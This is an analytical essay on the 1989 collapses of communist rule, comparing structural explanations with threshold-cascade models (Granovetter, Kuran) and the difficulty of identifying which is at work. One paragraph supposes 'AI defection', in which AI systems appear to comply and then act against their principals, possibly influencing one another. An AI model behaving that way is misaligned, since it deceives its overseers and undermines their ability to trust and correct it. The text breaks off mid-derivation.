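# Whether historical evidence can separate threshold cascades from structural causes: the 1989 collapses and warning signs of AI defection

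## What happened in 1989, and what are the two explanations?

The revolutions of 1989 ended communist rule in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania. All six countries belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, and communist parties had governed them since the late 1940s. Scholars explain the collapses in two main ways. Some point to structural causes, which are slow-moving conditions, such as economic decline or the loss of a foreign protector, that weaken a government whether or not anyone is protesting. Others point to a cascade, in which each group that joins the street protests leads the next to join.

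### The events

The sequence began in Poland, where strikes in 1988 pushed the government back into talks with Solidarity, the independent trade union it had suppressed under martial law in 1981. Formal Round Table negotiations opened on 6 February 1989 and led to partly free elections on 4 June. Solidarity won overwhelmingly, although the communists had reserved most seats in the lower house for themselves and their allies. By the end of August, Poland had a prime minister from the Solidarity camp. Meanwhile, the Hungarian communists were negotiating with their own opposition, and over the summer they opened the border with Austria.

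That border mattered most to East Germans. Thousands of them were on holiday in Hungary and saw a way to the West. Others crowded into the West German embassies in Budapest and Prague, and demonstrations grew at home, above all in Leipzig and Dresden. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, visited East Berlin in early October and publicly urged reform. The East German leader, Erich Honecker, had ordered repression, and on 9 October the authorities in Leipzig had ambulances waiting for casualties, but the security forces did not shoot. Honecker's party removed him later that month. On 9 November the government lost control of the Berlin Wall crossings and the Wall opened.

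The remaining three governments fell within about six weeks. Todor Zhivkov, who had ruled Bulgaria for 35 years, resigned on 10 November. Students marched in Prague on 17 November, the Czechoslovak party leadership resigned a week later, and the dissident playwright Václav Havel became president on 29 December. In Romania, protests broke out in Timișoara in mid-December, and the security forces opened fire. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian leader, fled Bucharest on 22 December, and a firing squad shot him three days later.

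The six governments fell in different ways, which matters for both explanations. The sociologist Jeff Goodwin notes in *Owners, Rulers, and Rebels* that the communists of Poland and Hungary, who faced comparatively well-organised opponents, negotiated their way out of power. In East Germany and Czechoslovakia the opposition was weak, and the ruling parties gave in only after huge demonstrations and strikes. An explanation based on people joining crowds therefore fits Leipzig and Prague better than Warsaw and Budapest, where much of the change was negotiated.

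### The structural explanation

The best-known structural theory of revolution dates from 1976, when the sociologist Theda Skocpol published *France, Russia, China*. She compared three countries that had great social revolutions with similar countries where revolution failed or never came. Peasants in all the old agrarian monarchies resented their landlords and tax collectors and had reason to rebel in almost any decade, yet only a few of those monarchies fell to revolution. Skocpol argued that since grievance was nearly constant, it could not explain the difference.

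On Skocpol's reading, the strength of the state varied. Richer and better-armed foreign rivals put each monarchy under military pressure, and it needed more revenue to keep up. In France and China, landowners inside the administration blocked the reforms that would have raised the money. In Russia, the First World War overwhelmed a government that had been modernising with some success. The administration and army then broke down, which gave rebels an opportunity. Her sharpest comparison is between Russia in 1905 and in 1917, when many of the same groups rose with the same grievances. In 1905 the war with Japan had been limited and ended quickly, so the Tsar could bring loyal troops home and crush the revolt. In 1917 the army was disintegrating. Skocpol treats economic crises as short-term triggers of unrest and denies that they are the underlying cause.

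Her theory needs changes before it can apply to 1989, since she was writing about peasant societies and the crowds of 1989 were urban and educated. A larger problem is that the East European states had not broken down in her sense. They kept their police, armies and means of surveillance, and, as Goodwin puts it, "only the ruling parties' political will to employ them foundered". An observer could in principle check beforehand whether an army had fallen apart, but a ruling party's will to shoot is much harder to observe, and it may depend on how many people are already in the square.

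Structural accounts of 1989 therefore rest on different conditions, three of which recur. One is stagnation. The sociologist Daniel Chirot (1990), in *What Happened in Eastern Europe in 1989?*, describes economies in which officials fixed prices and directed investment according to political influence, so nobody could measure which factories were worth running. These economies ended up with a large stock of heavy industry on a late-nineteenth-century pattern and a chronic shortage of goods people wanted. Goodwin adds that because the state owned and planned nearly everything, people who could not find decent goods blamed the government, whereas people in a market economy might have blamed bad luck or their employer.

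Debt was another problem. Several governments borrowed heavily from the West in the 1970s, planning to buy modern technology and repay the loans with exports. According to Chirot, managers invested the money in obsolete plants, and the Polish and Hungarian governments also spent some of it on consumer goods to keep people content. When the loans came due, governments had to raise prices, which led to unrest.

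The last condition was Moscow's withdrawal of its military guarantee. Under the Brezhnev doctrine, the Soviet Union had claimed the right to use force to keep its allies communist, as it had in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Gorbachev abandoned the doctrine, and Goodwin calls this change a necessary but not sufficient condition for what followed. Chirot argues that Gorbachev did so because the Polish and Hungarian armies were unreliable, so a serious uprising would have required Soviet troops, and he could not pay for an occupation and also reform the Soviet economy. Chirot believes that Gorbachev decided this some time in 1988, but concedes that he cannot prove it, because the documents were not available.

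Hardly anyone disputes that these conditions mattered, but it is hard to explain with them why the collapses came in 1989. Chirot himself points out that specialists had known the defects of these economies for decades, and that none of those defects answers the question "Why 1989?" Poland's sharpest economic decline came in the early 1980s, when the government was able to impose martial law and push through price increases. East Germany had 200 cars for every 1,000 inhabitants and was in no immediate economic crisis. Walder (1994) observes that communist governments more widely had obvious problems for decades, during which most of them remained remarkably stable. This objection is strongest against stagnation and debt. It is much weaker against the Soviet withdrawal, which did come late in the decade, so a defender of the structural view will want to rely mostly on that.

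### The cascade explanation

The cascade explanation starts from the idea that one person's decision depends on other people's. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) illustrates this with a riot. The risk of arrest falls as the riot grows, so most people will join only once enough others have. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must already have joined before that person does. At that point, the person begins to see the benefits of joining as greater than the costs. People with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls instigators, will riot alone. Someone who would never riot has a threshold of 100%.

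His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, so a threshold is the same number whether it is given as a count or a percentage. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, another has 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

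If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, and the riot ends there. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, while the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1.

Granovetter puts the process into one equation. Let r(t) be the number rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. Everyone whose threshold the current riot has reached will be rioting at the next step, so

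r(t+1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the original crowd F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, F(2) = 3, and the count climbs by one each time until it reaches 100. In the altered crowd F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so it sticks at one. But the altered crowd is not a peaceful one. F(2) is 3 and F(3) is 4, which means that if a passer-by had broken a second window, the two people with threshold 2 would have joined and the riot would have gone all the way. The same crowd can produce one rioter or a hundred depending on an accident, and nothing about its members' grievances would differ between the two cases.

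Granovetter concludes from this that it is "hazardous" to infer what individuals are like from what a crowd did. The original crowd and the altered one are almost identical, but a newspaper would report the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. By the same reasoning, a full square in Leipzig in 1989 does not prove that East Germans had become much angrier than they were in, say, 1985, nor does an empty square in 1985 prove that they were content then.

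In Granovetter's riot example, anyone can count the rioters. Kuran, an economist, added that people may conceal what they want. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) defines a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference as the one they display. Preference falsification is displaying a public preference that differs from the private one because of social or political pressure. People who do this avoid punishment but lose some self-respect. Kuran reasons that this loss is greatest for those who dislike the government most, so they stop pretending earliest, when the opposition still looks small. A person's threshold therefore depends partly on their private preference.

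A government can therefore look secure when its support is close to collapse. Because private preferences are hidden, nobody can tell how close others are to joining the opposition, and a minor event can start a run of defections that surprises even the people in it. Poland may be an example. Goodwin reports that the communists there expected to win enough support in contested elections to form a government or at least join one, but once voters had something like a secret ballot, they rejected the communists. That fits Kuran's argument, though it would also fit a leadership that had simply stopped listening to the public.

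Kuran presented the paper in March 1988, and his cases are the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. He therefore did not tailor the argument to 1989. But the paper does not predict which government will fall or when, so the events of the following year could not confirm it as they would a successful forecast.

### Rain or imitation

Suppose someone at a high window sees a hundred umbrellas open in a busy square within half a minute. It may have started to rain, and each person felt the drops and acted alone. Or one nervous person may have opened an umbrella, and the people nearby took it as a sign of rain and did the same, until umbrellas were open across the square. If the watcher can see only the umbrellas, both explanations predict the same data, which makes them observationally equivalent with respect to those data. Watching more carefully from the same window may not help tell them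 apart.

Other data might separate the two explanations. A wet pavement would show that it had rained, but not that people had ignored one another. An awning over half the square would be more useful, because people under it stay dry. If they open their umbrellas too, something other than rain has prompted them. This test works only if the awning keeps out the rain and the people under it can see the others. Identification means showing that the data, together with openly stated assumptions like these, fit one explanation and rule out its rivals.

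One explanation for the 1989 collapses is that many people responded to the same causes, such as economic decline and Gorbachev's change of policy. The other is that people copied one another, as when marchers in Leipzig took courage from the previous week's march. The most accessible records, the dates on which governments fell and the size of the crowds, do little to show which explanation is right. Kuran also distrusts explanations written afterwards, because once a revolution has exposed hidden conflicts, a writer with a little imagination can find material in them to support almost any social theory.

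The two explanations may be compatible. Granovetter says he takes people's preferences as given and does not ask how they came to hold them, which leaves room for decline, debt and Soviet policy to have shaped the thresholds. Skocpol is concerned with why a state cannot suppress a revolt, and says little about why a particular person joins on a particular evening. Goodwin, whose approach is close to Skocpol's, already combines the two. He writes that growing confidence in Soviet tolerance fed a "revolutionary bandwagon", a phrase he takes from Kuran. On this combined view, structural causes change people's thresholds, and a cascade determines when the collapse happens.

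Combining the two explanations is attractive, but its flexibility is a reason for suspicion. If structural change can move thresholds by any amount and any small event can start a cascade, the combined view would fit a collapse in 1989 as easily as one in 1985, or none. It can be tested only if it specifies what would have happened under different conditions. If the Soviet withdrawal was enough by itself, East Germans would have protested in the autumn of 1989 even if they had been unable to see one another. If joining depended on seeing others join, the same withdrawal without the early marchers might have left Honecker's party in power for some years longer.

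There is similar uncertainty about the causes of AI defection, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people it works for after appearing to comply. If several systems begin to misbehave at about the same time, the cause may be something their training had in common, or one system may have influenced another, and the remedy depends on which it was. For both the 1989 collapses and AI defection, the question is whether slow causes and mutual influence are competing explanations or parts of the same one, and what evidence could show which.

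## How can slow structural change and a sudden cascade both be at work?

The combined view is only useful if it specifies how much a structural change moves people's thresholds and how large an event must then be to start a cascade. Kuran's 1989 model is a good starting point because it derives each person's threshold from what they privately want and the penalty for saying so. Economic decline mainly changes what people want, while a weaker police force mainly lowers the penalty, and these changes have different effects in the model.

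### How one person decides

Kuran represents politics as a line from 0 to 1. The government stands at 0, the opposition stands at 1, and neither moves. Everyone else has a private preference x somewhere on the line but has to side publicly with one camp or the other. Because one voice among millions will not change the outcome, people consider only how each choice affects them personally.

People choosing which side to support publicly weigh two payoffs. The reputational payoff comes from other people's rewards and punishments, and it grows with the size of the side a person joins. The integrity payoff is the satisfaction of being honest, and it is greatest when a person's public position matches their private one.

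Let E be the share of people expected to side with the opposition. Write G(1 − E) for the reputational payoff from supporting the government, O(E) for the payoff from supporting the opposition, and I for the integrity payoff. Someone with private preference x gets I(x) from siding with the opposition and I(1 − x) from siding with the government, so that person joins the opposition when

I(x) − I(1 − x) > G(1 − E) − O(E).

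People switch to the opposition when they would gain more in integrity than they would lose in reputation. As the expected opposition grows, the loss in reputation shrinks, and people with milder objections to the government begin to switch.

The integrity payoff separates Kuran's theory from an earlier one by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people care only about personal rewards and punishments. If Tullock were right, everyone would change sides as soon as the opposition offered the better deal. Kuran points out that this did not happen in Iran in 1978 and 1979. Many of the Shah's supporters switched to Khomeini as the Shah weakened, but not all at once, and some held out at great risk even after he had fallen.

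### Where expectations settle

Kuran makes the strong simplifying assumption that everyone has the same expectations and payoff functions, so people differ only in their private preferences. For each expected size of the opposition, E, there is a single cut-off, and people whose private preference lies above it join the opposition. Kuran calls the curve of these cut-offs the threshold function. It slopes downward because a larger expected opposition persuades people with weaker convictions to join. Granovetter's thresholds can be read from the same curve, since a person's threshold is the value of E at which the cut-off has fallen to that person's private preference.

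The curve can also be flat at its left end, because if the expected opposition is small enough, even a person who agrees with it completely will stay silent.

The other ingredient is the distribution of private preferences, which gives the share of people above any cut-off. Kuran weights people by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. A small but influential group can therefore carry out a revolution.

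Kuran's starting case shows how the two curves work together. Suppose people expect 70% to support the opposition. The cut-off is then 0.5, but only 20% of people have private preferences above 0.5, so only 20% join. People revise their expectation downward until they expect no opposition at all. The cut-off is then 1, nobody joins, and the expectation is correct. An equilibrium is an expectation that turns out to be right, and on a graph it is a point where the two curves cross. This condition has the same form as Granovetter's F(r) = r, except that Kuran divides F into two parts that can move separately.

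The starting case has only that one equilibrium, so the government is safe whatever people expect. In Kuran's next case, an economic downturn makes people more sympathetic to the opposition, and the curves cross at 0, 0.5 and 0.8. A society at 0 or 0.8 returns there after a small disturbance, but one at 0.5 does not. If people expect 45% to support the opposition, support falls to zero, whereas if they expect 55%, it rises to 80%. The crossing at 0.5 is the tipping point, the level of participation above which people joining leads more people to join.

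### What prepares a revolution and what starts one

Kuran uses the model to distinguish the long-term causes that make a revolution possible from precipitants, the events that start it.

A rise in the expected size of the opposition can start a revolution only if a tipping point already exists. If the tipping point is at 20%, an event that convinces people that a quarter of the country supports the opposition will be enough. In the starting case there is no tipping point, so no change in expectations, however large, can bring the government down.

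Slow structural change can lead to a sudden cascade by shifting the threshold function. This shift occurs when opposing the government becomes easier or supporting it becomes less rewarding. A moderate shift lowers the tipping point. A large enough shift removes the calm equilibrium, and the opposition then grows without any further trigger.

A change in private preferences can help make a revolution possible but cannot start one by itself. Kuran describes a case in which 20% of the population comes to agree completely with the opposition, yet nothing happens because none of them will go first. He quotes the Russian revolutionary journal *Narodnaya Volya* as saying that no village ever revolted merely because it was hungry. He also cites a study by Snyder and Tilly, who found that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 was uncorrelated with the degree of mass discontent.

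His historical cases fit this pattern, although he chose them himself and knew how they ended. He attributes the revolutions in France and Iran mostly to a relaxation of repression. Louis XVI's officials had lost the will to repress, and the Shah, hoping to forestall American pressure over human rights, had given the press more freedom and opened some military trials of civilians to the public. In Petrograd in February 1917, raw recruits had replaced the experienced regiments, which were at the front. On the day the uprising began, people queuing for food, 20,000 locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and women marching for Women's Day were all in the streets.

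The structural conditions of 1989 also divide along these lines. Stagnation and debt mainly affected private preferences by making people want a different system, while the Soviet withdrawal mainly affected the threshold function by making opposition less dangerous. If Kuran is right, the economic conditions could have lasted for decades without a revolution, as they did, while the withdrawal could have both prepared the collapses and started them. This explains the timing better than discontent alone does. But it is an interpretation of 1989 in the model's terms, and the fit is not evidence that people really were watching one another.

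Kuran also proposes a measure of how close a society is to upheaval, which he calls revolutionary potential. He takes the distance from the calm state to the alternative stable state, subtracts the distance from the calm state to the tipping point, and divides by the largest possible change. A society scores highly if a small jump in expectations would produce a large change. The table gives his values for six cases, with opposition support running from 0 to 1.

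| Kuran's case | Calm state | Tipping point | Alternative stable state | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| More discontent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| More discontent, and opposition costs less | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The same discontent, and opposition costs less still | none | none | 1 | 0 |
| Further discontent, with costs as in the third row | 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 |
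| Discontent as in the starting case, but opposition costs much less | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

The last row shows why discontent still matters. Opposition has become much easier, but few people privately want change, so support rises from nothing to 5% and stops there. It could rise the other 95 points only if expectations jumped, which has not happened.

The position of the calm state cancels out of the measure, leaving only the gap between the tipping point and the alternative stable state. When there is no tipping point, the score is 0, so a government that no change in expectations could topple gets the same score as one that is certain to fall. Over time, the score would climb towards 1 and then drop to 0 when the government became doomed. Kuran describes the measure as the potential stored in the status quo, which explains the zero, since nothing remains stored once the cascade is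 under way. To serve as a warning signal, though, the score would need to be reported with the number of equilibria.

### A worked example

The following example shows how these quantities change as a society drifts. Its numbers are invented, since nobody measured the thresholds of East Germans in 1989. Suppose that thresholds in a large population follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so that about two-thirds of people have thresholds within 15 points of the mean. As in Granovetter's model, people with thresholds below zero will protest alone. Unlike his rioters, people go home if the crowd falls below their threshold.

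Let m be the mean threshold and r the percentage protesting. The percentage willing to protest in the next round is

F(r) = 100 × Φ((r − m) / 15),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. The crowd is at rest when F(r) = r.

Suppose the mean threshold is 35%. If 10% of the population comes out one day, only about 5% have thresholds that low, so 5% come out in the next round, then 2%, and the protests settle at about 1%. If 30% come out, 37% have thresholds that low, so the crowd grows to 37%, then 55%, then 91%, until nearly everyone has joined. The initial turnout that separates these two outcomes is just below 25%.

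Structural change enters by lowering the mean. The table gives the solutions for four values, along with Kuran's measure.

| Mean threshold | Protesting in the calm state | Tipping point | Extra protesters needed to reach it | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4% | 34% | 33 points | 0.66 |
| 35% | 1.2% | 25% | 24 points | 0.75 |
| 30% | 4.4% | 13% | 9 points | 0.87 |
| 28% | no calm state | none | none | 0 |

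In the first three rows the two explanations are complementary. The mean threshold determines how large a triggering event has to be, and the event, if it comes, determines the date. An event that brings an extra 10% of the population into the streets does not bring down the government when the mean is 35%, but does when it is 30%. An observer needs the mean to explain why the same event failed the first time and succeeded the second, and needs the event to say on which day the government would fall.

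Each five-point fall in the mean shrinks the spark by more than the last. At a mean of 30% the spark is still nine points, but it reaches zero when the mean falls to just over 29%. At that mean, the calm state and the tipping point meet, with about 8% of the population protesting. Below that mean, the curve F lies above the line F(r) = r all the way up, so the protests have no level at which to settle.

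In the last row, the mean is 28% and the square starts empty. The 3% who will protest alone come out first, and the crowd grows in successive rounds to 5%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 9%, 11%, 13% and 15%. Four rounds later it reaches 96%. Drift alone determined the date, without a strike, shooting or mistaken announcement.

Structural change therefore prepares a collapse and also helps determine its timing, along with the cascade. Suppose the mean threshold begins at 35% and falls by one point a year. With no disturbances, the calm state disappears in about six years. If an event once a year brings out an extra 10% of the population, the government falls in the fifth year, when the mean reaches 30%, which is about a year earlier. A single event that brought out an extra 24% at the beginning would have moved the date forward by six years. The effect of disturbances on timing depends on how large they are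 and how fast the mean falls. In a country where large disturbances are rare and conditions are deteriorating quickly, they may have very little effect.

People are still copying one another in the last row. Without seeing the crowd, everyone but the 3% would have stayed at home. The cascade explains why nearly everyone joined and why the end came so fast, but not why it began when it did. Evidence of a cascade is not evidence that a chance event set the date, or vice versa.

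### Why Kuran reaches a different conclusion

The example seems to contradict Kuran's claim that a change in private preferences cannot start a revolution by itself. In the example, a fall in the mean threshold starts a revolution, and people's thresholds would fall if they came to dislike the government more.

The difference comes from the flat stretch of Kuran's threshold function. Consider someone with the strongest possible private preference for the opposition, x = 1, at a time when nobody expects any opposition. That person stays silent if

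I(1) − I(0) < G(1) − O(0),

that is, if the most integrity anyone can gain by speaking out is less than the reputation a lone dissenter loses. Private preferences cannot go above 1. If this inequality holds, then no amount of extra discontent will produce a first protester, and the calm state at zero survives however angry people become. Only a change in the payoffs or in expectations can end it. A normal distribution has no such limit. It always includes some people who will act alone, and as the mean falls there are more of them, until enough are in the street to bring out the rest.

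Kuran's claim therefore holds for societies where even the most convinced opponents won't oppose the government openly until others do. It can fail elsewhere, even within his own model. In the last of his six cases, opposition has become easy enough that 5% already support it openly, so the flat stretch is gone. If private opinion then turned far enough against the government, the equilibrium at 5% would vanish and the opposition would take over without any spark. Kuran partly allows for this when he says that a discontented person would not go first unless integrity gave that person immense satisfaction.

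East Germany and Czechoslovakia both had dissidents, such as Havel, who spoke openly and suffered for it, but their existence does not settle whether these societies had the first movers that would have made drift enough. Kuran treats committed activists as part of the opposition's leadership and excludes them from the population whose choices he models. His claim depends on whether ordinary people would protest alongside only a handful of known dissidents.

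### Spread and chance

The worked example changes only the mean threshold. Granovetter also varied the spread alone, using 100 people whose thresholds were normally distributed with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation rose from zero, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. Beyond that it declined gradually towards 50, because a very wide distribution contains many people who would never join.

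Solving F(r) = r with his numbers gives the same answer. With a mean of 25, the calm state disappears at a standard deviation of 12.2, when about 6% are rioting. Below 12.2, the curve F(r) crosses the line y = r three times, as in the first three rows of the table above. At 12.2 the lower two crossings merge, and above it only the crossing near 100% remains.

Granovetter remarks that this account is purely mathematical and that there is no obvious sociological reason for so abrupt a change, but part of the reason seems fairly clear. A wider spread around the same average puts more people at the low end. When the standard deviation goes from 10 to 12.2, the number of people with thresholds of 5 or less rises from about two to about five, which is just enough to satisfy a threshold of 5. The suddenness comes from the same feedback as in the other cases.

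Many structural changes affect people unevenly. Price rises, for example, may ruin one town and leave another alone. Such changes can remove the calm state even if average willingness to protest stays the same. In the worked example, with a mean of 30%, increasing the standard deviation from 15 to 16 points is enough. A researcher who compared only averages would see no change and would be inclined to credit the collapse to a triggering event.

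These calculations assume that people know their own thresholds exactly and always act on them. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) relaxed that assumption in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. They drew 100 crowds of 100 people from Granovetter's critical distribution, with mean 25 and standard deviation 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, the cascade reached nearly everyone in 25% of the crowds and failed in the rest, depending on which people were drawn. They then made decisions slightly random, so that people occasionally joined too early or failed to join on time, with an average error rate of about 3%. With this change, every crowd reached full participation within about 25 rounds.

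The reason noise does not make crowds harder to predict here is close to Granovetter's own result. Averaged over a large crowd, this much noise has the same effect as adding a random amount to each person's threshold in every round, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The combined spread of thresholds and noise is about 15 points, well above the critical value of 12.2. In the worked example, the same noise would remove the calm state at a mean of 30%, but not at 35%.

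Macy and Evtushenko also found that noise can start a cascade even when there are too few willing first movers, because a few people sometimes act out of character. They call this spontaneous instigation and suggest that it may help to explain the collapse of the Soviet Union, although they did not test the idea on historical data. If they are right, some cascades have no precipitating event that a historian could find, only a handful of people who did something they would not have done on another day.

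Group size also affects how much chance matters. In groups of 1,000 the noisy cascades reached everybody within about ten rounds, while outcomes in groups of ten remained very uncertain. If everyone responded to the whole crowd, chance might average out in a country of 16 million people and leave structure to decide nearly everything. But people pay more attention to those they know. Granovetter tried giving friends' choices extra weight in the original crowd of 100, where everybody ends up rioting. In most of the settings he and his colleagues tried, the most common result was a single rioter. A large country may behave more like many weakly linked small groups, where chance matters most, than like one crowd of millions.

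### Other ways of dividing the work

Most current scholars of revolution would accept some combination of structure and collective action. *Within and Beyond the 'Fourth Generation' of Revolutionary Theory* describes the prevailing approach as treating revolutions as amalgams of systemic crisis, structural opening and collective action, but calls it an unfulfilled agenda. A likely reason is that saying these factors combine does not specify how much of each is needed. Threshold models at least specify this, and they leave room for disagreement about what structure does.

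One possibility is that centralised political institutions delay a collapse but make it larger when it comes. *Centralized Institutions and Cascades* (Rubin, 2014) models governments that can impose several kinds of sanction at once, such as economic, legal and social ones. These governments suppress dissent well when shocks are small, because few people will risk losing everything together, but they are also more likely to suffer cascades that bring massive change. The communist states fit this description closely, since the same authorities controlled jobs, courts and police. In a related simulation, *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution* (Makowsky and Rubin, 2013), preference falsification increases with centralisation and the resulting cascades are larger. In this account, a structural condition raises the tipping point, which protects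 the government for a while, and increases how far support will fall once people pass it.

Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, gives beliefs a larger part. In his model, a revolutionary vanguard uses violence to change people's beliefs about the level of anti-government feeling. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly will not. Structural factors influence how many people are expected to mobilise in the first. So two countries with the same economy and the same police could differ in whether a revolution is possible, because people think a revolt is conceivable in only one of them. Kuran gives leaders a similar role. He describes Khomeini organising strikes and demonstrations to convince the Shah's supporters that the Shah would soon fall, even while Khomeini privately doubted that the movement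 would win.

In an essay for History News Network, the sociologist Randall Collins distinguishes tipping point revolutions, in which crowds mobilise until the rulers lose their nerve, from the state breakdown revolutions that Skocpol and others studied. He argues that a tipping point revolution with no long-term structural basis is only moderately successful at best, and that some end in civil war. On this view, structure matters mostly for what a revolution achieves, and a crowd may well bring down a structurally sound government. Collins counts the fall of communism among the major revolutions and says he predicted it using state breakdown theory. If his argument is correct, the lasting changes after 1989 are evidence of structural causes, but they don't show whether gradual drift or a chance event determined the year of the collapse.

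## Why does the record of 1989 fit both explanations?

The worked example calculated turnout from known thresholds. A historian of 1989 has to infer the causes from the turnout, and several different causes lead to nearly the same turnout.

### Three ways to fill a square

The three candidate explanations are drift, spark and common shock. The worked example covered the first two, in which people respond to the crowd. In drift, falling thresholds remove the calm state, and in spark, an event pushes turnout over the tipping point. Under a common shock, people ignore the crowd. Each person has a level of safety at which they would protest, and something makes protest safer for everyone at about the same time, such as a signal that Soviet troops will stay in their barracks.

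The table shows the last six rounds of each process. The drift and spark columns use the bell curve from the worked example. The mean threshold is 28% for drift and 30% for the spark, where an event brings out an extra 10%. In the common shock column, the levels of safety people require are assumed to follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, on a scale from 0 to 100.

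| Round | Drift | Spark | Common shock | Safety level behind the common shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 17% | 13% | 33 |
| 2 | 15% | 19% | 15% | 35 |
| 3 | 20% | 24% | 20% | 37 |
| 4 | 29% | 35% | 29% | 42 |
| 5 | 54% | 62% | 54% | 51 |
| 6 | 96% | 98% | 96% | 76 |

The common shock reproduces the drift figures exactly, and it could reproduce any other turnout figures too. It gives a turnout of T when the safety level is 50 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(T), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function used earlier. So crowd sizes alone, however accurate, cannot refute the claim that people ignored one another. Refuting it would require knowing how safe people believed protest to be.

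Safety has to rise faster and faster to produce the figures in the table. That pattern isn't absurd, though it may look suspicious, because a government that is losing its nerve makes larger concessions as it goes.

Even a direct measure of how safe people felt would not by itself separate the two explanations. If the police held back because the crowd had become too big to disperse, the marchers had made one another safer, which is the kind of influence Granovetter had in mind. If the police held back because Moscow would not support them, the cause was a common shock. An East German deciding whether to march would have noticed the same fall in danger either way.

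Drift and spark are easier to tell apart because they differ at the beginning. In the drift run, turnout rises from 3% to 13% over eight rounds, while in the spark run it jumps from 4% to 14% at once. Accurate counts of the early, small protests would show the difference, but these are probably the least accurate counts in the record, since a censored press had little reason to report a protest of a few dozen people.

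### What a person's joining reveals

If researchers knew people's thresholds, they could calculate what a crowd of a given size would do, but a person's behaviour reveals a threshold only roughly. Suppose a woman stays at home when 5% of her town is marching, doesn't check again for a fortnight, and joins when she finds 20% in the street. Her threshold is above 5% and no higher than 20%. If she had joined the first time she looked, her threshold could be anything up to 5%. If she never joined, and the largest crowd she saw was 60%, we would know only that her threshold is above 60%. Statisticians call such data censored, because they give only a range in which each value lies.

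*The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* (Berry, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) shows that the difficulty arises even among three friends. One will act alone, and the other two each need to see one friend act first. The second to act has seen one friend act, but the last has seen two. Researchers usually take the number of active friends at the moment of joining as the threshold, so they would record the last friend's threshold as 2 when it is actually 1.

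The errors can be large. In one simulation, Berry and colleagues gave everyone except a few initial activists the same threshold, 20% of their contacts. The usual method instead produced a roughly even spread of thresholds, and about 10% of people appeared to need all their contacts to act first. Thresholds were also harder to determine in denser networks. In networks of 1,000 people with an average of 12 contacts, about 721 people joined, and the researchers could determine the thresholds of 113. With an average of 20 contacts, 983 joined, and they could determine the thresholds of 13.

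They then looked at 50 hashtags on Twitter, where every message has a timestamp. About a fifth of the adoptions still had uncertain thresholds. For 19 of the hashtags, the researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether seeing more friends use a tag made a person more likely to use it, depending on whether they took the highest or lowest possible value for each threshold. The conflict was more common where adoption came in bursts. The protests of 1989 also came in bursts, and nobody has a timestamped record of when each person in Prague saw the crowds.

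Part of this error can be corrected. Berry and colleagues fitted a model to the people whose thresholds they knew precisely and used it to estimate everyone else's, which cut the average error from between 3.1 and 8.1 times the unavoidable minimum to about 1.15 to 1.35 times. Fink, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Observability of Complex Contagion in Empirical Social Networks*, found that observed thresholds were biased whether or not people needed several contacts to persuade them, but the researchers could still distinguish the two kinds of spread on a real Twitter network from Nigeria. But Berry and Cameron, in *A new method to reduce overestimation of thresholds with observational network data*, prove that in virtually all such processes on complex networks, even an observer who sees every step cannot measure some thresholds correctly.

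For 1989, the larger problem is that these methods rest on two assumptions, which Berry and colleagues state. One is that people influence each other. In the common-shock column of the table, the crowd still has some size when each person joins, so a researcher could calculate a "threshold" for people who never had one.

The other assumption is that thresholds stay fixed, but on the combined view, structural change was lowering them throughout the period. The woman in the example might have had a threshold of 30% when she first looked, and news from Moscow might have brought it down to 3% by the time she looked again. That value lies outside the range calculated for her. Either a growing crowd or a falling threshold could explain her behaviour.

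### The reflection problem

Even far better records, such as a survey of every person's participation and circumstances in hundreds of towns, might not be enough to separate the two explanations. The economist Charles Manski showed why in a 1991 working paper, *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, and published the argument in a journal in 1993. He called it the reflection problem. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) explains the name by comparison with a person and a mirror. The two move together, and an observer who knew nothing about mirrors could not work out which was making the other move.

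Blume, Brock and colleagues write his model as an equation with separate terms for influence and circumstances. Let a be how much a person takes part in protests, and A the average of a in that person's town. Let z be the person's own circumstances, such as how badly shortages affect them, and Z the town's average of z. Then

a = k + cz + dZ + JA + e,

where k is a constant and e stands for personal factors that average out to zero. The number c is the effect of a person's own circumstances. The number d is the effect of living among people in similar circumstances, whatever those people do. J is influence, that is, how much a person's participation rises when the town's does. The cascade explanation needs J to be well above zero.

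Averaging the equation over the whole town gives A = k + cZ + dZ + JA. Provided J is less than 1, this rearranges to

A = (k + (c + d)Z) / (1 − J).

So the town's average behaviour is fixed by its average circumstances. Putting this back into the original equation gives what economists call the reduced form, in which A no longer appears:

a = k/(1 − J) + cz + [(d + Jc)/(1 − J)]Z + e.

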